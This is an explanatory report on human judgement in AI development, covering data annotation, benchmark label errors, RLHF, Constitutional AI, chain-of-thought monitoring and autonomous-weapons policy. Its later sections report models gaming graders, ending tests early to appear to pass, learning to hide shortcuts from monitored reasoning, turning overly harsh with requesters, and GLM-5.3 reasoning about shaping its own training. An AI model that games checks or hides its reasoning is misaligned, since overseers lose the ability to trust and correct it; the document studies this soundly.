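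Kuo and colleagues found that half of their training data, chosen this way, gave nearly the same performance as all of it. They also considered labelling time, because a neuroradiologist had to outline every bleed and the time per scan varied by up to a thousandfold. Selecting by uncertainty alone favoured massive bleeds, which take longest to outline, so the first round yielded only 8 scans. When the software also weighed the predicted labelling time, the same budget covered 94. Less detailed labels save time too. *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required* (Teneggi, 2022) reports that one label per scan worked about as well as a label on every image within it.

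In active learning, the software chooses the question and the person answers it. Interactive machine learning gives the person more initiative. They look at the model's current results, decide what to correct and quickly see the effect. An early program with a similar approach was Biomorphs, which accompanied Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The user repeatedly picked a favourite figure, and the program generated the next set from it. This let the user steer the result directly, but only by choosing from the options on the screen.

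### When two readers disagree

A label is only as good as the reading behind it, so teams often have two people label the same cases. Suppose two radiologists label 100 scans:

| | Reader B: bleed | Reader B: no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: bleed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: no bleed | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 scans, so observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would occur even if each reader handed out the same number of labels at random. Both would then say "bleed" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and both would say "no bleed" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which makes chance agreement 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers have filled:

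κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare findings. In Chilamkurthy and colleagues' study, three senior radiologists read 491 head scans. Any two agreed on 88% to 91% of the scans about whether there was a bleed, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.81. For subdural bleeds, which collect beneath the brain's outer covering, they agreed about as often (88% to 93%), but kappa was only 0.49 to 0.60. About one scan in nine had such a bleed, and readers who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance.

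How a team should handle the 15 disputed scans depends on why the readers disagreed, which kappa doesn't measure. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and distinguished five sources of trouble. The CT examples below are illustrations.

| Source | Example on a CT scan | Possible remedy |
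|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired reader misses an obvious bleed | Retrain the reader or give feedback |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't mention old bleeds | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The scan is too blurred to tell | Reprocess or drop the scan |
| Subjectivity | Readers differ on how faint a trace deserves a flag | Refine the instructions or categories |
| Identity | The project needed a radiologist's reading, but an AI supplied it | Remove that annotator's labels |

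The team must then decide on the final label. It can ask a third reader, keep both answers or leave the scan out. It would have 20 positive scans if it required both readers to see a bleed, and 35 if one were enough. A tool trained with 35 positive scans would probably flag more patients. The radiologists may have no say in which rule the team uses. Several of Harvey's interviewees believed some of their cases were truly ambiguous, yet needed a single label for the next step.

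Chilamkurthy and colleagues used the majority reading of three radiologists as the answer for each scan, which hid large differences between the radiologists. One found only 41% of the skull fractures in the majority reading, while another found all of them.

The readers may also be wrong about the 85 scans on which they agree. Harvey and colleagues mainly argue that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because annotators can share a wrong assumption or follow the same poor instruction. They recommend further checks, such as giving the same person the same case again later. This takes little effort but is rare. In one count they cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing it.

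### Errors in widely used test sets

Wrong labels do different damage in training and in testing. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a head CT project that had too many scans for a second reader to check them all. The team gave priority to the labels used for tuning and testing, because random mistakes in training data do fairly little harm to a model, while a wrong label in a test set causes a correct answer to be counted as an error.

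In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, had 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or about 6%.

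ImageNet's builders, Russakovsky and colleagues, had reported a far lower error rate. They checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five errors, or 0.3%. Part of the gap comes from how errors were defined, since Northcutt's total includes 597 images that showed both the labelled object and another one, and 598 on which the workers reached no majority. Excluding these leaves 1,721 errors, or 3.4%, which is still about ten times the builders' figure.

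Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet. But larger models had reproduced more of the mistakes, so a developer relying on a noisier test set could pick the worse model. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, one smaller model would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels.

Labelling errors persist in tests of language models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that developers rarely revisit labels after release and often build new tests from old ones, so errors pass from one test to the next. The paper describes a statistical method for flagging suspicious items. Of the items flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

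### Experts and models as annotators

Medical projects needed experts early on. Imaging Technology News' *RSNA AI Challenge Breaks New Ground* (2020) reports that more than 60 volunteer neuroradiologists helped create what was then the largest public collection of labelled brain-bleed scans. It held 25,272 examinations, and the annotators worked without the patients' medical histories, as *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* notes. A clinician who later reviews a scan flagged by an AI tool trained on these labels normally has the patient's history, and so may know something that the tool could not have learned from the labels.

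As models improve, checking their answers can require specialists in other fields too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks, each in their own subfield. Most of the supposed model errors they examined came from faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. After the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one from a 50-question test of condensed matter theory, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

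On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the same model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. These two scores are less directly comparable, because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The auditors also checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find cases where it had matched a wrong reference answer. Still, experts had written the questions in both tests, so expertise alone had not prevented bad labels.

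Software also makes labels, and did so before language models were good at it. For one of their test sets, Chilamkurthy and colleagues used a program that extracted findings from radiologists' written reports on 21,095 scans. In a check on 1,779 reports, the program recognised 98% of the reported bleeds. The radiologists had written the reports to guide treatment, and their findings were only later used as labels.

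Language models extend this to harder judgements but make new kinds of mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a medical benchmark whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4. An automated audit flagged problems in 40 of its 55 types of question. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. Physicians confirmed the errors in all seven reviews they carried out, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

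Using models to check people's labels doesn't settle disagreements either. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), models from three companies audited a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the kind developers use to train reward models. Any two models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs they judged, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone confirmed 191 wrong labels. Requiring two models to agree reduced that number to 118, and requiring all three reduced it to 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were, so someone still has to decide how strict the audit should be.

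Harvey's interviewees found that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, but that the AI errors were harder to explain. Some also struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models without permission, so a team that pays for human judgement may not know whether a person or a model made the annotations.

### Recording how people made a dataset

A hospital that buys the CT tool would want to know whether its labels included old bleeds, whether the readers saw patients' histories and how the team settled disputes. The finished labels don't show any of this, so researchers have proposed several kinds of documentation to record it. The best known is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed as a standard account of why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. A datasheet can help a developer see that a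 dataset doesn't fit the intended use, but it doesn't correct the labels.

Adoption has been patchy. Harvey and colleagues point out that many papers still don't describe their annotation process at all. Practitioners also regularly find errors in public datasets but don't publish them, so the next user has to find the same errors.

Where no law requires documentation, developers decide how much to disclose, and they can also stop sharing details they once published. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported in 2022 that 40 contractors had labelled data for one of its projects, and described how they were selected and their location, age and education. It gave no such details for GPT-4 the following year.

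### What annotators can decide

According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most of the categories and instructions, while annotators are treated as interchangeable labour. OpenAI's 2022 project was somewhat more open because its developers revised the guidelines partly in response to feedback. But they had also screened applicants for how closely their judgements matched the developers' own, so high agreement in such a group partly reflects whom the company hired.

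Annotators have some influence, since their answers help determine what a system treats as right or wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that annotators lack real authority over how they work and for what purpose. An annotator who thinks a category is badly drawn usually has to apply it anyway or leave the job.

The power to reject mostly lies with the people who commission the work. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as annotator error, then rejected the work of many annotators and did not pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the annotators lost pay for someone else's mistake and the instructions were not fixed. Researchers can reject a whole dataset, as Harvey and colleagues had previously done with a collection of tweets after inspecting a sample. The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit could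 exclude a faulty question, which gave them more authority than any ImageNet crowdworker had.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proposes that annotators should be able to refuse projects that conflict with their community's values, and should help write the guidelines. The paper contrasts this with passively receiving instructions, which suggests that neither right is common today.

Working conditions can make it even harder for workers to object. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which four participants examined data annotation for content moderation, where workers label hateful or violent material so that a model can learn to filter it. The participants cited the journalist Perrigo's 2023 reporting on annotators in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour and had inadequate psychological support. They also observed that layers of subcontracting distance AI companies from responsibility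 for such conditions. These layers presumably also make it hard for a worker to tell the developer that an instruction is wrong. The participants gave examples of why that matters, such as annotators unfamiliar with queer culture labelling drag performances as harmful.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, describes improvements at some companies, where teams have revised annotators' pay, offered them mental health support and improved their communication with engineers. The review doesn't measure how common these changes are. Better communication could let annotators report a bad instruction before it affects thousands of labels, but the engineers would still decide whether to change it.

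## How did human judgement become part of training?

When a radiologist labels a scan, there is usually a right answer, such as whether it shows a bleed, but many different letters of condolence could satisfy the same request. Most people can tell a kind letter from a clumsy one without being able to state a rule, so developers began to collect people's judgements of a model's own outputs and train the model on them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

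Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. This works well when programmers can write the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to write this way. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple version often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a robot rewarded whenever its camera saw no crumbs could cover the camera.

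Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of a system's behaviour, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then supplied the reward for everything the system did. This method can be used for tasks that people cannot demonstrate, such as moving a body with many joints and a non-human shape. People also don't have to reward each action directly during the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice a system may need.

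### From comparisons to a reward

For a language model, the method has four steps:

1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same request.
2. People say which output they prefer.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every output a score, so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well on the reward model.

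The developer can then repeat the cycle with fresh outputs from the improved model.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If r_a and r_b are the scores of outputs a and b, the usual rule is:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the reward model scores one condolence letter 2.1 and another 1.0, the gap is 1.1. Since 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75, the model predicts that a rater would choose the first letter about 75% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

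To fit the scores, the developer penalises the reward model for each comparison by −log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is −log(0.75), or about 0.29, if the rater picks the first letter, and −log(0.25), or about 1.39, if the rater picks the second. If three out of four raters choose the first letter, a gap of 1.1 between the scores gives the smallest total penalty. The scores reflect how divided the raters were, but not their reasons. The fourth step then pushes the model towards the first letter, even if the raters who disagreed had noticed something important.

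### Simulated robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, since people make some mistakes even on easy pairs.

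To save effort, the software trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Kuo and colleagues later chose CT scans for labelling in a similar way. The gain was less dependable for the reward models than for the CT scans, and on some tasks this selection gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

For most of the tasks, the researchers hid a known reward formula from the system to measure how well human feedback could replace it. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real formula. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. On the driving game Enduro, training with human feedback worked better than training on the game's score, because contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short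 clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers also tried goals that had no formula, such as a good backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

The method was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They described this as reducing the cost of "human oversight". That is a broad use of the phrase, because the contractors supplied preferences but the procedure gave them no way to stop the training or reject its result.

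### Teaching a language model to follow instructions

The same method suited language models, which had a similar problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word in internet text, and a likely next word is not always helpful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make the model more helpful with the team of about 40 screened contractors described earlier. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

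| Stage | What the contractors did | Prompts (requests to the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Wrote good responses for GPT-3 to imitate | About 13,000 |
| Comparison | Ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, to train the reward model | About 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, because the reward model scored the responses | About 31,000 |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

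In tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the model had to rely only on the text it was given, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

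However, the contractors often disagreed. Those who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Random choices between two responses would match about half the time, so this is a kappa of roughly 0.45, well below that of Chilamkurthy's radiologists on whether a scan showed a bleed. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. They could hardly have done much better, given how often the contractors disagreed.

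The researchers made the decisions that the contractors' rankings depended on. For training, they gave priority to helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but for the final evaluation they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also stopped asking whether an output was potentially harmful, because contractors had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and researchers. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted.

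During the reinforcement learning stage, nobody had to approve any response, so no contractor was a human in the loop in the narrow sense.

### Written principles in place of ratings

Collecting tens of thousands of ratings is expensive, and if the developer changes the goal, people have to rate outputs again. Nobody can read all the ratings and work out what goal they represent. A model can also learn behavior from them that the developer did not intend. Crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic gave high ratings to evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects.

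Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human ratings of harmfulness with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The model repeated the criticism and rewriting until it had done both four times for each request, and the researchers then trained another model on the rewritten answers.

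The second stage worked like reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that an AI made the comparisons. The model being trained produced two responses, and a separate feedback model chose between them according to one of 16 principles. One principle favoured whichever response was more typical of "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices.

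People still supplied much of the data. They made 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, 43% of the total, while the AI made the 182,831 for harmlessness. People had also written 42,496 of the provocative requests. Crowdworkers then judged the finished models in about 18,000 comparisons and found those trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human ratings, with little loss of helpfulness.

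This comparison slightly favors the AI. The researchers told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, but the people whose ratings had trained the older kind of model had received no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which those people could also have followed.

Bai and colleagues write that the list of principles provides the "only human oversight". This is another broad use of the phrase, since a list cannot monitor a model or intervene. Outsiders can read 16 principles and object to one of them, which they can't easily do with 100,000 ratings. But a list also leaves more of the decisions to fewer people. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them.

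A mistake in a principle also spreads further than one rater's mistake. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of these methods, points out that an AI grader applies a flawed principle consistently and so efficiently trains the flaw into the model. Careless errors by different raters partly cancel out. The review also describes research in which AI feedback made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led researchers to propose combining AI and human feedback.

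By 2026 developers had automated more than the ratings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's most capable models, finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved. In training, people write principles, decide what to reward and penalise, read samples of the model's output, and examine how its behaviour changes during a run. The last two matter because a model can score well without doing what its developers wanted.

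### Learning to satisfy the grader

Training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake, whether a person, a formula or another model does the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the table-tennis game Pong, they collected all the human comparisons at the start and then left the reward model unchanged. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Its play had changed during training, and it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

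Ouyang and colleagues added a mathematical restraint. Leaving out a further term that preserves the model's other abilities, the quantity that training maximises is:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The fraction is the probability that the new model gives this response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give the response, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the reward falls by 0.23. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point to get a high score, but it also discourages useful changes.

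AI graders have the same weakness. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One model added similar reassurance to its answer to a racist question. The reward model had presumably learned that harmless answers tend to contain comforting language.

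The researchers tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and used many principles because a single one gave less robust scores. They also recorded how strongly the feedback model favoured a response, not just which one it chose. When the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it became almost certain every time, so they limited its recorded confidence to between 40% and 60%. Under the preference formula, 60% confidence corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, so no single comparison could push the scores far apart.

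Another way to address the problem is to build a better grader. Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 pairs of responses and found that larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Reasoning in writing before choosing made the larger models more accurate still. AI-written criticism improved the rewritten answers of small models but made little difference for large ones. Even the largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, so a person who relied on them to grade an answer would still have had to check them.

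Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are much better critics. But Bai and colleagues set two conditions for AI supervision that apply to models of any age: the supervisor's abilities must keep up with the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned with the developer's goals. The second condition is hard to verify because the developer also has to train the supervisor, and can run into the same problem there.

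Newer models still game their graders. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to do so in rare cases during training. Automated tests often grade programming tasks, which gives a model a simple way to cheat. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes 2025 OpenAI research in which a model ended the tests early so that its program appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that could also read the model's written reasoning caught 95%.

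### The penalty in Google's training run

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, can show an overseer that a good score came from a shortcut, but it is incomplete evidence. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. According to Naru News, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four. Still, the OpenAI result shows how much an overseer can lose without the text.

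Google accidentally trained a model to mention its shortcuts less often in its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces a passage of Google's safety report with further details. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

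Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, and that actual shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them. The figures would then work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts rose, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. An overseer who tracked only the wording would have seen a 61% fall and might have concluded that the penalty was working. Reading the reasoning would still have revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so it remained useful, but less so than before.

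Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The OpenAI research is consistent with this. When researchers penalised a model's reasoning for mentioning cheating, the mentions disappeared, and the model cheated less but did not stop. The effect on cheating differed between the two cases, but in both the reasoning became a worse guide to how much the model cheated.

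Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone who monitors the model after release may depend on that reasoning to notice misconduct, and cannot recover evidence that training has taught the model to leave out. Whoever sets the penalty may never meet the person monitoring the model, and in this case the penalty was applied to the reasoning by mistake.

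Overseers can also trust a model's reasoning too much because nobody has measured how easily the model can control it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what its written reasoning contains better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not yet exist.

### Examining the training run itself

Google's researchers discovered the effect of the penalty by looking back at how the model had changed during the run. Testing only the finished model would have shown that it said little about shortcuts, but not that it had said more about them before the penalty took effect.

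*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) gives another reason to look at training itself. While reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, the researchers noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. The tests had not mentioned training, and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

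In their examples, the model appeared to believe it was protecting the goals its developer wanted. The worry is that a model with other goals could reason the same way, behaving well during training to keep its goals from being changed and then pursuing them once it was in use. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn a high reward. If so, training against a grader may have also taught the model to think about the training process, and people who inspect only the finished model would be checking it at the stage when good behaviour is least informative.

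Researchers are also trying to find out which parts of training produce such habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer who knew that a reward encouraged deception could change that reward, instead of adding a penalty that might only teach the model to hide the deception.

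Such findings help only if someone acts on them by changing the rewards or halting the run, and the developer normally makes that decision. Outside researchers may not learn what happened during training. Højmark and Newman found the reasoning in tests they could run themselves, but could only urge developers who see it in their own training runs to disclose it publicly.

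## How did the debate on autonomous weapons extend human control to design and testing?

A company that trains a language model mostly decides for itself when to inspect or halt the training, but an army buying a weapon can turn down the design, insist on tests or reject the finished product long before anyone has to authorise a strike. The public debate about autonomous weapons nevertheless began with the decision to strike. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which classed weapons by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which took a different approach.

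### Two approvals before anyone fires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If an operator can watch the weapon and stop an attack, it counts as operator-supervised, which corresponds to a human on the loop. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the individual target or specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. A "fire and forget" missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will meet only the chosen target.

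The US Department of Defense allows weapons that choose their own targets. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Designers must instead let a commander or operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines 17 other terms but not this phrase.

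Much of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches a battlefield. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original version, already covered design, development, purchase, testing, fielding (putting a weapon into operational use) and use. US policy thus extended control to design and testing from the outset, several years before diplomats agreed on similar language. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice:

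| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design would allow commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
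| Stopping an attack | The weapon will stop or ask the operator if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
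| Later changes | | Staff will monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the use of the weapon |

If the officials refuse, the project stops, whereas Ofqual's advisers could not stop the exam algorithm. The officials must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, so a developer can't get approval for a cautious version and then field a very different one.

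The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The exempt weapons must still be tested, but the purpose is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and that decision affects every later use.

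Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision left the 2012 ambiguities in place and made it easier for the United States to keep developing such weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

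### Pressure on the directive in 2026

The 2023 revision changed little. One official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DOD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, noted for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the wording on human judgement had stayed the same. Scharre wrote that a change would have been very significant because the United States had built its position at the United Nations around that wording.

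A larger change may now be under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum calls for AI that commanders can monitor and correct, and it keeps them accountable, but it also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

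The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. This affects another form of control before use, the limits that developers set on their own products. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The administration sees this as a matter of who commands the armed forces, but it also means that developers would lose their power to refuse at an early stage.

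A Senate committee has moved in the other direction with a draft defence bill of June 2026 that, according to Liang, would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, and intervene or take manual control. The military would also have to record how a weapon selected its targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version would guarantee that anyone does the checking well. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to verify that the weapons work, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that AI weapons projects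 don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners wanted a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgement. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, took up the idea. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out token approval. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has little idea what the weapon is about to hit.

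The debate over what makes human control of weapons meaningful soon extended to how they are designed. In a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. They added that developers must design and test the weapon, and armies must train its operators, so that control is effective. Without testing, operators can't predict what a weapon will do, however carefully they decide whether to launch it.

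International law already required states to assess new weapons before anyone chose a target. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the organisation Article 36 is named, states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But a lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack, which this review does not address.

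### Six points of involvement

Diplomats brought these ideas together in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The group's 2018 report listed six points at which people are involved with a weapon, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies these points to an imaginary drone that searches an area for enemy air-defence radars and attacks any it finds.

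| Point in the 2018 report | What people might do |
|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | Ministers decide whether the country should have such a drone |
| 1. Research and development | Engineers define which signals count as an enemy radar |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers measure how often the drone mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, and officials certify or reject it |
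| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | The army trains crews, and a commander sets the area and time of a search |
| 4. Use and abort | An operator launches the drone and can call it back |
| 5. Assessment after use | Investigators compare what the drone hit with what the crew intended |

Only point 4 resembles the original dispute over who approves a strike. Even there, the operator approves a search and may never see the particular radar before the drone attacks it. The engineers at point 1 arguably have more influence than the operator over which objects the drone will hit, although they don't know where or when anyone will use it.

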